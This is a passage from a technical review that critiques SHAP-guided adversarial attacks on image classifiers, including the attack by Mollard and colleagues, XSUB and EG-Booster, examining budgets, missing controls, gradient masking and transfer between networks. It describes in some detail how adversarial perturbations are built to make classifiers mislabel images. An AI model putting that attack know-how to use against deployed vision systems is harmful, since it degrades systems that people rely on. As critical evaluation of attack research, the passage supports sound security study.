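| 0.90 | +0.001 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | +0.003 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | −0.004 | 0.30 | −0.10 (0 after clipping) |

If the experiments used the printed formula, the attack ignored the sign of the SHAP values and reduced contrast at influential pixels. Some of those changes would then probably have worked against the attack, since in a linear model they would raise the correct label's score. Mollard and colleagues did not try reducing contrast by the same amounts at randomly chosen dark and bright pixels, which would be a useful control.

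If the experiments followed the text, there was little room for the outward changes. A feature at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05 before it reaches white, and a black one can't get any darker. On MNIST, clipping would cancel most of the outward changes. Without clipping, the attack would produce values below 0 or above 1, which an ordinary image file can't store. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose whether to clip, because it isn't possible to tell from the published rates which version produced them.

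### How brightness limits the attack

Both versions can change only features near black or white. In an image whose brightness values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 40% of the features qualify when h is 0.2 and 60% when h is 0.3, before the SHAP threshold removes most of them. At any strength, the attack would leave a hazy photograph unchanged if all its values were between 0.35 and 0.65. Nearly every pixel in an MNIST digit qualifies.

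Colour also matters, because each channel counts separately. A pure red pixel, with values (1, 0, 0), qualifies in all three channels, while a mid-grey pixel qualifies in none. A light brown pixel, with values (0.75, 0.5, 0.25), qualifies in two channels if h is 0.3 and in none if h is 0.2.

The attack's success can therefore differ between two sets of cat photographs only because one has harsher lighting, even on the same classifier. FGSM has no such restriction. Mollard and colleagues report neither the brightness distributions of their datasets nor the share of features that the attack changed, so the effect of lighting can't be separated from the other differences between the datasets.

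### Four datasets and their networks

Animal Faces contains portraits of cats, dogs and wild animals. Mollard and colleagues shrank these images from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64. Woman and Man Faces contains human portraits. Cats and Dogs Filtered shows whole scenes, with the animals in varied poses and surroundings. The researchers used transfer learning to adapt EfficientNetB7, a large pre-trained convolutional network, to Cats and Dogs Filtered, and built smaller convolutional networks for the other three datasets.

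| Dataset | Picture size | Network | Accuracy before attack | Mislabelled after iterative FGSM | Mislabelled after SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Faces | 64×64×3 | 3 convolutional layers, about 76,000 parameters | 99.5% | 52% (ε = 0.2) | 73% (ε = 50) |
| Woman and Man Faces | 64×64×3 | 3 convolutional layers, about 76,000 parameters | 97% | 69% (ε = 0.2) | 98% (ε = 60) |
| MNIST | 28×28×1 | 2 convolutional layers and a dense layer, 450,000 parameters | 99% | 34% (ε = 0.2) | 60% (ε = 1.5) |
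| Cats and Dogs Filtered | 160×160×3 | EfficientNetB7, over 66 million parameters | 98% | 98% (ε = 0.01) | 89% (ε = 80) |

The FGSM here is the iterative version by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call it nearly identical to PGD except for the random starting point. It should therefore be a reasonably strong attack to compare against if it runs for enough steps, but Mollard and colleagues don't state how many they used.

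They also don't say how many pictures they attacked. If there were 100 per dataset, the 52% for Animal Faces would have a margin of error of about ten points either way from random sampling alone. Mistakes the networks made before the attack matter less, because accuracies were at least 97% and such mistakes could add at most three points.

The SHAP attack did better by 21 to 29 points on the three small networks but fell 9 points behind on EfficientNetB7. The experiment can't show whether attribution loses its advantage against large models, because other differences could have caused the reversal. Cats and Dogs Filtered, the only dataset used with EfficientNetB7, also has the largest pictures, the most varied scenes, the only pre-trained backbone and a different FGSM budget from the others. It is also unknown whether Mollard and colleagues froze the backbone or updated its weights, which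 affects how much of the network's behaviour came from pre-training.

Network size alone poorly explains the differences in the table. The MNIST network has about six times as many parameters as the face networks, yet both attacks did worst on it. Mollard and colleagues would have had to train the small network and EfficientNetB7 on the same images at the same resolution to isolate the effect of capacity. They could have isolated the effect of pre-training by training a second EfficientNetB7 from random weights. Other researchers have varied the backbone in a controlled way, though not with this attack.

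The number of features may partly explain FGSM's success against EfficientNetB7. To first order, an L-infinity attack raises the loss by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so the rise tends to be larger for pictures with more features. A Cats and Dogs picture has 6.25 times as many features as a face picture, but ε was 20 times smaller. To produce the same rise in loss, FGSM would have needed an average absolute gradient per feature about three times as large. Resolution is therefore probably not the whole explanation, unless the Cats and Dogs pictures needed a smaller rise in loss to change label.

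The two face datasets come closest to a controlled comparison. Mollard and colleagues describe both networks in the same terms, and FGSM had the same budget on both. Both attacks did better on human faces, FGSM by 17 points and SHAP by 25. This suggests that the data can make a large difference even when the architecture is almost the same, but the datasets also differ in their number of classes. With two classes, the label changes once confidence in the correct one drops below 50%, whereas with the three classes in Animal Faces, the correct label can still rank first at 34%. The same drop in confidence is therefore less likely to change the label on Animal Faces. Mollard and colleagues also mention a 50% cut-off when they discuss the Animal Faces examples. If they used it to calculate the rates as well, they may have counted some pictures as misclassified even though the correct label still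 ranked first.

### Budgets matched by eye

Mollard and colleagues chose each attack's strength by eye, adjusting ε until the changes to the pictures were barely noticeable. They concede that the changes are visible on MNIST, where they aimed instead for slight and comparable visibility. The resulting FGSM budgets vary widely. An L-infinity budget of ε = 0.2 on 12,288 features allows an L2 size of up to 0.2 × √12,288, or about 22. On Cats and Dogs Filtered, with ε = 0.01 and 76,800 features, the maximum is about 2.8, so the per-feature budget is 20 times smaller and the L2 maximum about 8 times smaller.

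The higher budget is hard to reconcile with imperceptible changes. Carlini and colleagues write that L-infinity noise of size 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures completely unrecognisable. The comparison is inexact because the face pictures are twice as wide and high as CIFAR-10's, but 0.2 is more than six times the 0.031 that researchers often use for CIFAR-10.

The L2 size of the SHAP attack also has a limit if the strength is the suggested 1/(20σ). Each selected feature then moves by |φ|/(20σ), and the average of φ² is about σ², so for N features the L2 size can't exceed about √N/20. This limit is 5.5 for the face pictures, 1.4 for MNIST and 13.9 for Cats and Dogs Filtered. FGSM's limit is four times as large on the first three datasets and one-fifth as large on the last. The attack with the smaller L2 limit did better on every dataset, so a larger limit can't explain either attack's wins.

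That conclusion depends on σ, which Mollard and colleagues don't report. Their strengths of 50, 60, 80 and 1.5 match the suggested setting only if σ was about 0.001, 0.0008, 0.0006 and 0.03, respectively. The conclusion also holds only for the L2 norm. At the suggested settings, and ignoring clipping, the SHAP attack moved each feature it changed on Cats and Dogs Filtered by at least ten times FGSM's L-infinity limit and still did worse. A fair test would give both attacks the same budget in the same norm, then repeat the comparison at several budgets.

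The choice of comparison attack also matters. Mollard and colleagues argue that SHAP has an advantage because it accounts for how strongly each pixel influences the output, while FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. But gradients also have magnitudes, and an attack with an L2 budget uses them. Carlini and colleagues recommend Carlini and Wagner's attack as a starting point for that norm. Without a comparison against an L2 attack, a benefit from varying the size of the changes across pixels could be mistaken for a benefit from SHAP.

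### Gradient masking and how to check for it

Mollard and colleagues attribute FGSM's uneven results to gradient masking. They report that some FGSM attacks raised the network's confidence in the correct label. They conclude that the SHAP attack is more robust where gradients are misleading, because SHAP values describe the model's output and don't depend on the loss function.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways in which a defence can make gradients useless to an attacker. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because a step has no derivative or the computation is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary with randomness in the network or its input. Exploding or vanishing gradients become too large or too small to use, often after a very long chain of computations. Of the nine defences Athalye and colleagues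 studied from a 2018 machine-learning conference, seven relied on such effects. They broke six of these completely and one partly, mostly by finding better gradients. Ordinary networks can have the problem too, because gradient masking can be unintentional, as *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes.

SHAP might help when the network labels a picture with great confidence, because the loss around that picture can be so flat that the computed gradient is zero or mostly rounding error. SHAP compares the picture with a baseline some distance away, so it can still detect a feature whose effect has levelled off. Deep SHAP, for instance, works with differences from a reference value, as *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. But some SHAP explainers do use gradients. *Explaining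 Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) computes SHAP values for images with a variant of integrated gradients. Mollard and colleagues list several methods for computing SHAP values but don't name the one they used, so it is unclear how far their attack avoided gradients.

The reported success rates are weak evidence of gradient masking. The paper describes the SHAP attack's results as stable and FGSM's as variable, but on the three datasets where FGSM had a budget of 0.2, its rates span 35 points and the SHAP attack's span 38. FGSM looks more variable only because of its 98% on EfficientNetB7, the deepest network. That result also counts against the idea that depth made the gradients vanish. If it had, FGSM should have failed most often on EfficientNetB7, but it succeeded there with its smallest budget and failed most often on networks with two or three convolutional layers. Overconfidence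 may still have flattened the gradients, but FGSM may also have been run with too few steps.

The first five rows below are the warning signs Athalye and colleagues list that masking may have occurred. The last row is one of the checks Carlini and colleagues added when they expanded that list.

| Comparison | Warning sign | What Mollard and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| One step against many | One step succeeds more often | Only iterative FGSM |
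| Attacks with and without gradients | The attack without gradients succeeds more often | SHAP beat FGSM on three datasets, with unmatched budgets and an unnamed explainer |
| Unlimited budget | Success stays below 100% | One budget per dataset |
| Random sampling | It finds adversarial pictures that gradient attacks miss | No test with random noise |
| Larger budget | Success does not rise | A remark that SHAP's effect is more sustained as ε grows, but no curve |
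| Twice as many steps | Success rises, so the attack had not finished | No number of steps |

The unlimited budget is the most useful of these comparisons. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same solid grey, which would give a classifier an error of at least 67% on three equally common classes. An attacker who uses the budget well should reach 100%. Iterative FGSM reached only 52% on Animal Faces at 0.2. Athalye and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist such attacks, and it mislabelled 53% of the pictures at a budget of 0.031. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and different pictures, but an undefended network should not resist an attack about as well at more than six times that budget. Something probably went wrong with FGSM on the small networks. A curve of success against budget, with enough steps at every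 point, would help show whether the cause was the gradients or the way the attack was run.

Another easy test would be to change the loss function, which Carlini and colleagues point out can sometimes give an attacker useful gradients. If FGSM succeeded using the network's raw scores instead of its final probabilities, the flat loss was the obstacle, and the attacker would not need SHAP to get around it.

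The SHAP attack could fail the unlimited-budget test for a reason unrelated to masking. It never changes mid-range features, so a low-contrast picture can keep its original label even with an infinite ε. If the attack fell short of 100%, the results would have to be broken down by how many features it could change in each picture.

To support the broader claim that SHAP resists gradient masking, researchers would need to run the attack on a network known to mask its gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend validating any new attack in this way, on defences that others have already broken or models made faulty on purpose. Mollard and colleagues used ordinary networks, with no independent sign that any of them masked its gradients.

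Passing the checks would not rule out masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five warning signs. In one test, on 100 classes of ImageNet, the noise raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the defence. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), the usual way to confirm masking is to design an attack strong enough to find the adversarial pictures that standard gradient attacks miss. The SHAP attack could serve that purpose if it found such pictures at the same budget. Comparing the attacks picture by picture, as Carlini and colleagues advise, would show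 whether it did, but Mollard and colleagues give only overall rates.

### No test on a second network

Mollard and colleagues tested each altered picture only on the network they had used to make it. Their results therefore bear only on whether the method can be reused, not on whether a picture made to fool one network also fools another.

Most pairs of these datasets share no labels, but Animal Faces and Cats and Dogs Filtered both have "cat" and "dog". Mollard and colleagues could have enlarged altered cat and dog portraits from the first dataset to 160 by 160 pixels and given them to EfficientNetB7. Enlarging a picture smooths the perturbation, so they would have needed unaltered portraits, enlarged in the same way, as a control.

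### XSub, another SHAP attack on images

There appears to be no published replication of the attack. The closest comparison is *XSUB* (Vu, Lai and Nguyen, 2024), an independent method posted in September 2024, the month of the symposium. *XSUB* also uses SHAP to find the most important pixels, but it replaces them with important pixels from a picture of another class. That picture, called the golden sample, is the one that contains the highest SHAP value among a group of pictures from its class. The parameter K sets how many pixels the attack replaces, and α and β amplify what it takes out and what it puts in.

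They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network and on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, with a version of ResNet-50. Replacing one pixel gave best success rates of 79.62% on CIFAR-10 and about 80% on Imagenette. The method therefore seems able to work on both pairs, but because the dataset and network changed together here too, one rate for each pair can't separate the effect of the dataset from that of the network.

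The one-pixel figure also depends on extreme amplification. On CIFAR-10, success rose from 10.30% at α = 1 to 79.62% at α = 100. Pixel values start between 0 and 1, so a hundredfold amplification usually pushes them far outside that range. Vu and colleagues describe no clipping, and an attacker who had to save the result as an ordinary image file would probably do much worse. A more realistic setting replaced 90 of the 1,024 pixels with α = 1 and β = 3 and succeeded on 96.01% of the pictures, although changes to that many pixels are visible. Amplification also makes the attack easier to detect. With one replaced pixel and α = 10, a defence called Beatrix detected 12.40% of the altered pictures at β = 10 and 55.56% at β = 100.

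Vu and colleagues write that they counted only pictures that the network labelled correctly before the attack, which is the right denominator. But they report 9,806 such pictures for CIFAR-10 and an accuracy of 82%, which would give only about 8,200 of the standard 10,000 test pictures. They must have excluded some misclassified pictures, because otherwise an attack that did nothing would have had a success rate of 18%, higher than their lowest rate.

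They call the attack black-box because the attacker sees only the model's outputs and their explanations. Their experiments use Deep SHAP, which needs access to the network's internals, so in practice the attack requires the model's operator to publish these explanations. Like Mollard and colleagues, they do not report testing finished adversarial images on a second network.

An attack can use SHAP to choose which features to change without also using it to decide how to change them. *A DeepSHAP-based Adversarial Attack on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* uses Deep SHAP only to select a small set of influential features in network traffic, then changes them with PGD. It reports success rates competitive with FGSM and PGD, with much sparser changes. Comparing the same design on images with PGD restricted to an equal number of random pixels would show what the SHAP values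 contribute.

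## Adding explanations to existing attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

An attacker can also keep an established attack and use explanations only to correct it. This makes it easier to measure how much the explanations contribute, because researchers can compare the attack with and without them.

### The saliency-map attack

Attacks guided by maps of important pixels predate SHAP. Papernot et al. introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The Jacobian is the table of derivatives ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, the rates at which the score for each label j changes as each pixel i gets brighter. For a target label t and a pair of pixels, let α be the pair's combined effect on the score for t and β its combined effect on all the other scores. The attack picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with a positive α and a negative β, and brightens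 both pixels by a fixed step. For example, it picks a pair with α = 0.3 and β = −0.2, where −αβ is 0.06, over a pair with α = 0.5 and β = −0.05, where −αβ is 0.025. It then recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the label changes or it reaches its limit.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the attack succeeds 97% of the time and changes 4.02% of the features, but is very slow. One reason is the number of feature pairs, which is 306,936 for an MNIST digit and 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 picture with its 3,072 features. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) introduced more flexible variants, one of which can choose a different wrong label at each step. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports tests of these variants on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. One variant changed an average of 34.8 pixels, or 4.4%, of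 an MNIST digit.

The Jacobian measures how sensitive the classifier is to small changes in the current image, so this attack doesn't depend on a baseline image. SHAP values do depend on one, and the later attacks that use them are affected by the mismatch between attribution and sensitivity.

### Random noise with and without SHAP

In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) tested explanation guidance on seven malware classifiers and a convolutional network for MNIST. Their unguided MNIST attack, which adds random noise to a digit's background but not to its white strokes, reduced the network's accuracy from 99.4% to 33.1%. When they restricted the noise to pixels with positive SHAP values for the correct label, accuracy fell to 24.67%, a further relative drop of about a quarter.

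This is some evidence that the signs of SHAP values help. A random selection of background pixels would normally do less damage than noise on the whole background, but the SHAP selection did more. Amich and Eshete did not test a random selection of the same size or state how strong the noise was.

MNIST also suits this method unusually well. Noise can only brighten a black pixel. In a linear model with SHAP's usual baseline of average values, a black pixel has a positive SHAP value only if its weight is negative, so brightening it lowers the correct label's score. The black pixels that SHAP selects are therefore the ones where noise can only help the attack. Most pixels in a photograph can get brighter or darker, so random noise would often move the selected pixels the wrong way.

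Amich and Eshete also recomputed the SHAP values after the attack and counted a changed pixel as an error if it still supported the correct label. Guidance reduced the share of changed pixels counted as errors on MNIST only from 49.4% to 43.4%, which they attribute partly to inaccurate and unstable explanations. But the measure can also penalise useful changes. For example, if a pixel has a weight of 1 and a baseline of 0.5, darkening it from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the correct label's score by 0.2. The change still counts as an error because the pixel's attribution falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and so remains positive.

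### EG-Booster step by step

The noise experiment led to EG-Booster, which Amich and Eshete posted in August 2021 and presented at a security conference in 2022. It takes the output of any existing attack and edits it pixel by pixel:

1. Run the existing attack, and compute SHAP values for the original picture and its correct label.
2. Restore each pixel with a negative SHAP value to its original brightness. If the existing attack had succeeded and the restoration brings back the correct label, undo the restoration.
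3. If the classifier still gives the correct label, add a random change to each pixel with a positive SHAP value, and shrink any change that exceeds the budget. Start with pixels that the existing attack left unchanged, then return to the others.
4. Stop as soon as the label changes.

Amich and Eshete use only the sign of each pixel's SHAP value to choose which pixels to change. They leave pixels with negative values unchanged because those pixels already count against the correct label. The sign does not determine whether to brighten or darken a pixel.

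EG-Booster can't lower an existing attack's evasion rate, because it keeps every success of that attack and makes further attempts on the failures. Amich and Eshete emphasise that it helped consistently across attacks and networks, but only the size of the gains, not the absence of losses, can be evidence of SHAP's usefulness.

Restoring pixels leaves room for larger changes elsewhere under an L2 budget but, as with attribution masks, not under an L-infinity budget.

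In a linear classifier, restoring pixels can weaken a good attack. The three-pixel classifier from the theory section, with weights (2, 1, −1) and the picture (0.5, 0.9, 0.1), is an example. FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 lowers the score from 1.8 to 1.4, so the attack fails if the label changes only below 1.35. With a black baseline, pixel 3 has a negative attribution, so EG-Booster restores it and the score rises to 1.5. EG-Booster can't lower the score by changing the other two pixels, because FGSM has already moved them as far as the budget allows in the right direction. If EG-Booster rescued many failed gradient attacks on a real network, that would therefore be a sign of curvature or of poorly run attacks, as with masks.

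### Gains on three networks

Amich and Eshete report that EG-Booster raised evasion rates by an average of 28.78 percentage points on a seven-layer convolutional network for MNIST, 6.23 points on a network with four convolutional layers for CIFAR-10, and 5.41 points on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10. The rates in their table for the second network give an average gain of 6.16 points.

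These averages cover different attacks. The MNIST averages include two iterative attacks that were not run on CIFAR-10, and each CIFAR-10 average includes a black-box attack that was run on no other network. FGSM with an L2 budget appears only on CIFAR-10. The attacks also differ in how much they can improve, because one that already succeeds on 91% of the pictures can gain at most 9 percentage points.

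A fairer comparison is the share of each attack's failures that EG-Booster turned into successes. The table below gives the evasion rates without and with EG-Booster, followed by this share in brackets. The stated budget is 0.3 throughout.

| Existing attack | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L-infinity | 28.20% → 89.71% (86%) | 83.04% → 87.45% (26%) | 73.27% → 74.73% (5%) |
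| PGD, L-infinity | 55.09% → 88.69% (75%) | 91.07% → 92.34% (14%) | 86.25% → 86.76% (4%) |
| FGSM, L2 | Not run | 22.36% → 30.14% (10%) | 9.75% → 18.05% (9%) |
| PGD, L2 | 99.80% → 99.89% (45% of 20 digits) | 22.46% → 31.12% (11%) | 9.66% → 18.37% (10%) |

The benefit of adding explanations falls steeply from MNIST to CIFAR-10 for both L-infinity attacks. Between the two CIFAR-10 networks, it falls again under L-infinity but hardly changes under L2, a difference that isn't visible in the overall averages.

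Amich and Eshete calculate evasion rates over the whole test set, so the rates probably include images the network misclassifies even without an attack. The share of converted failures excludes those images. The number of images used is less certain for the ResNet-50. Amich and Eshete say they used 5,000 for FGSM and PGD, which would give rates in steps of 0.02 percentage points, but 9.75% and 73.27% aren't multiples of 0.02.

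### Why the benefit fell on CIFAR-10

Amich and Eshete found that the existing attacks on the CIFAR-10 network had already changed many of the pixels that support the correct label, so EG-Booster had fewer pixels to add than on MNIST. They suggest that this might explain the smaller gain, and the counts of changed pixels are consistent with that. EG-Booster increased the number of changed pixels by about 14% for FGSM on MNIST under L-infinity. On the CIFAR-10 network, it reduced the number by 36% for one attack and by about half for all the others.

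In a linear model, any pixel with a nonzero SHAP value has a nonzero weight, so FGSM would already have changed it. The limits on brightness would not have prevented this, since a black pixel can always get brighter and a white one darker. If FGSM left many supportive pixels unchanged on MNIST, the gradient at those pixels was probably zero, or too small for the computer to represent. In that case, the large gain on MNIST comes from a failure of the gradients, and one would expect a smaller gain on CIFAR-10 if the gradients worked better there.

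The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks also differ in both architecture and images, so their results can't isolate the effect of either. The ResNet-50 is much deeper than the small CIFAR-10 network and was adversarially trained, with L2 changes of up to 0.5. The drop from 26% to 5% for FGSM could therefore reflect the larger model, the training or both. Amich and Eshete would have needed an ordinary ResNet-50, or an adversarially trained version of the small network, to separate these effects.

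Under L-infinity, the existing attacks had already fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on 73% to 91% of the pictures, so the ones left for EG-Booster to convert may also have been unusually hard to attack. This can't explain the whole drop from MNIST, because under L2 most pictures remained and EG-Booster still converted only about a tenth of them. However, an L2 budget of 0.3 is much tighter, so even a good attack would leave many of those pictures correctly labelled.

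### The existing attacks on MNIST were weak

On MNIST, PGD scored 99.80% under L2 but only 55.09% under L-infinity. These results are hard to reconcile at the stated budget of 0.3. If a change has an L2 length of at most 0.3, no single pixel can change by more than 0.3, so every image allowed by the L2 budget is also allowed by the L-infinity budget. The best L-infinity attack must therefore succeed at least as often as the best L2 attack.

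If the L2 result is correct, L-infinity PGD missed adversarial versions of at least 44% of the digits. EG-Booster raised L-infinity PGD's evasion rate to 88.69%, but the attacker could have reached 99.80% without explanations by submitting the images from the L2 attack instead.

The other possibility is that the L2 attack had a larger budget. An L2 budget of 0.3 is tiny for MNIST, because it allows a change of only about 0.01 per pixel when spread evenly over all 784 pixels. The appendix to EG-Booster gives PGD an initial step setting of 0.5, a minimum of 2.0 and at most 100 iterations. The same three values appear in *Evasion Attacks against Neural Networks on MNIST dataset*, a tutorial for SecML, the software library from which Amich and Eshete took their MNIST network. The tutorial uses an L2 budget of 3.0, ten times as large. Amich and Eshete may have kept that value too, although the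 appendix doesn't confirm it.

The results for Carlini and Wagner's attack also suggest that changes were not limited to 0.3 in every L2 experiment. That attack succeeded on 99.00% of the pictures against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, while PGD succeeded on 9.66% under the same norm. Amich and Eshete describe Carlini and Wagner's attack as searching for a small change that works, with no fixed maximum size, so its success rate probably includes changes larger than 0.3.

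A larger L2 budget would remove the contradiction, but the L-infinity attacks would still look weak. Goodfellow and colleagues reached an 89.4% error rate on an ordinary MNIST network using one-step FGSM with a smaller budget of 0.25. Amich and Eshete's FGSM reached only 28.20% at 0.3, and EG-Booster raised that to 89.71%, about the same as FGSM alone on the earlier network. The networks differ, so the two FGSM rates need not match, but such a large gap between them suggests a problem with the attack or the gradients.

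The appendix doesn't settle which. For BIM, the basic iterative version of FGSM, it gives the range of the random start but not the step length or number of steps. The PGD settings may not describe the L-infinity run, because SecML's own PGD accepts only L1 and L2 distances. The momentum attack, which accumulates gradients over several steps, took ten steps of 0.06, enough to reach the edge of the budget, but fooled the network on only 41.34% of the digits. Too few steps therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a flat loss that masks the gradients is a plausible one.

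The final evasion rates on MNIST also suggest that EG-Booster's own search determined the result more than the attack it started from. Under L-infinity, FGSM, BIM and PGD started at 28.20%, 49.92% and 55.09% and finished at 89.71%, 89.08% and 88.69%, so the weakest attack ended slightly ahead. This supports the limited claim that a search which tests the classifier after each change can succeed where gradient attacks fail, but it doesn't show a gain of 60 points over a properly working FGSM.

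Amich and Eshete also tried budgets from 0.1 to 0.7 and report improvements throughout, so the gain is unlikely to depend on the choice of 0.3. They also report that a larger budget raised the evasion rate for most attacks, which implies that for some it did not. Unless those attacks were already close to 100% evasion, this is another sign of masking.

### The missing random-pixel control

The main results for EG-Booster include no comparison with randomly chosen pixels, so SHAP's contribution can't be separated from the search's. The search can query the classifier hundreds or thousands of times per picture and stops at the first success, so even searching in random order would probably make some failed attacks succeed.

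Shuffling the signs of the SHAP values among the pixels would be a good control. The numbers of pixels to restore and to change would stay the same, and the attack could be allowed the same number of queries. If the attack worked much better with the real signs than with the shuffled ones, the improvement would be due to SHAP. The noise experiment in the earlier paper comes closer to such a test, but it covers only MNIST and a very simple attack.

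One CIFAR-10 result gives a rough idea of what EG-Booster can do almost alone. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted labels, had an evasion rate of 14.04% on the small CIFAR-10 network. That network mislabels 13.59% of the test pictures without an attack, so HopSkipJump achieved almost nothing. EG-Booster raised the rate to 28.87% by fooling the network on about 17% of the pictures it still labelled correctly. One step of FGSM under the same L-infinity budget fooled it on about 80% of the pictures it originally labelled correctly. On this network, random changes guided by SHAP signs appear much weaker than a single gradient step.

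The reduction in changed pixels also needs a control. On the small CIFAR-10 network, EG-Booster removed about half of the changes made by Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the evasion rate stayed at 99.22%. Amich and Eshete take such reductions as proof that the attacks had made many unnecessary changes, which is reasonable. But EG-Booster checks the label after each restoration, so it might have removed many changes even if it had chosen pixels at random. And if about half of the SHAP values are negative, restoring nearly all of the pixels with negative values would remove about half of the changes.

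Amich and Eshete describe EG-Booster as suitable for black-box attacks, saying that SHAP has no access to the target model, but they used Deep SHAP, which isn't a black-box explainer. They also class the momentum attack as black-box, although its formula uses the gradient of the loss and they describe no surrogate model for computing that gradient. None of these results therefore measures whether adversarial examples transfer from one model to another.

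### Stability across runs

SHAP estimates can differ between runs on the same picture, which could make an attack based on them unreliable. In their earlier paper, Amich and Eshete ran SHAP 100 times on one MNIST digit and found that the values differed by about 1% on average. A difference of that size can change a ranking without changing any signs. For example, it can swap the order of two pixels with values of 0.0200 and 0.0199, but both remain positive.

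To test whether EG-Booster inherits SHAP's instability, Amich and Eshete ran it up to ten times on 1,000 pictures for each attack and compared the classifier's labels for the resulting pictures. The labels agreed almost perfectly between runs. They also measured how much SHAP's ten highest-ranked pixels overlapped between runs, and found less agreement. They conclude that EG-Booster avoids the instability because it uses only the signs of the SHAP values.

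The reasoning is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. A label has only ten possible values, and two runs can change different pixels and still end with the same label. A list of ten pixels out of 784 or more can differ in many more ways. Comparing the sets of positive pixels between runs would have tested the claim about signs directly. Values close to zero can change sign, and EG-Booster treats a pixel with a tiny positive value the same as one with a large value.

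The signs of SHAP values can be stable but wrong, for instance because of the choice of baseline. EG-Booster also computes the values only once, on the original image, so they may become outdated as changes to the image accumulate.

Attacks that use the size of the values are more exposed to instability. Mollard and colleagues and Vu and colleagues both select pixels by size, so small errors can move a pixel into or out of the selection. How much this matters also depends on the explainer. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two different maps that LIME produced for the same picture. LIME, like Kernel SHAP, works from partly blanked copies of the picture, and the maps differ because it chooses those copies at random. Gan and colleagues note that methods based on gradients or internal activations usually give the same map every time for a given picture, but that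 gradient maps can differ drastically between similar pictures. An attack that recomputed a gradient map after each change would therefore face a different kind of instability.

### The cost of computing attributions

EG-Booster took an average of 0.55 seconds per image on the MNIST network, 27 seconds on the small CIFAR-10 network and 82 seconds on the ResNet-50, with one Tesla K80 GPU. At those speeds, attacking 10,000 images takes about an hour and a half on the MNIST network and just over three days on the small CIFAR-10 network. Attacking 5,000 images on the ResNet-50 takes nearly five days.

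Amich and Eshete attribute the differences in running time to picture size and network size. EG-Booster queries the classifier as it works through the pixels, so more pixels mean more queries, and each query takes longer on a larger network. But a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3.9 times as many features as an MNIST digit, and the time rose 49-fold, so most of the increase must come from slower queries, slower explanations or a longer search on the pictures that resisted the attack. The threefold increase between the two CIFAR-10 networks can't come from picture size, because both take pictures of the same size.

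The computation SHAP needs grows for similar reasons. Kernel SHAP's regression has one unknown per feature, so without extra assumptions it needs at least about as many model runs as there are features. That means 784 runs for an MNIST digit, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 150,528 for a 224-by-224 colour picture, a common size for ImageNet classifiers. Grouping pixels into patches reduces this number, but then SHAP can't rank the pixels within a patch. Deep SHAP avoids a separate run for each feature, but its backward passes still take more computation as network depth and resolution increase. Averaging several explanations to make them more stable multiplies the computation again, a problem that Gan and colleagues set out to reduce.

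A 224 by 224 colour picture has 49 times as many features as a CIFAR-10 picture. If EG-Booster's time on the ResNet-50 grew only in proportion to the number of features, each picture would take more than an hour, and the larger input would also slow every query. Testing the method on thousands of ImageNet pictures would therefore be impractical on the same hardware, although newer processors and batched queries could make it much faster.

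The computation required may be one reason why explanation-guided attacks on images are rarely tested on several datasets, even in recent work. Mollard and colleagues' January 2026 attack is an exception. It changes all the selected features with one formula, so it doesn't need a query for every pixel. Pesce and colleagues used only ImageNet in their November 2025 study, and their attack is not an evasion attack. Neither study repeats EG-Booster's comparison with several established attacks, so EG-Booster's gains remain untested on larger images.

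## Attribution used to make adversarial images fool unseen models

An attacker can also compute attributions on a surrogate and use them to make adversarial images for a target they can't inspect. Papers on this approach test the images on other networks, so they measure example transfer directly. Most start from the premise that networks trained for the same task rely on similar parts of an image even when their architectures differ, so damaging the parts that matter to the surrogate should also fool the target.

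### How far attributions agree between networks

Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, show that heat maps of three pictures look alike on VGG19, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, and conclude that networks share their "attention". They use the word for the regions with high attributions, not the attention layers in a vision transformer. Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, make the same case with one picture on three networks. Both papers illustrate the similarity without measuring it, so the evidence for this premise is much weaker than the evidence for the transfer rates of the attacks based on it.

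A measurement would need to control for the object's position. If a dog fills 40% of the frame, two heat maps can overlap heavily because both cover the dog, even if one network depends on its ears and the other on its fur. Two networks can also depend on the same pixel but need it to change in opposite directions. For this reason, the masked transfer approximation uses gradients inside the mask, not the overlap between masks.

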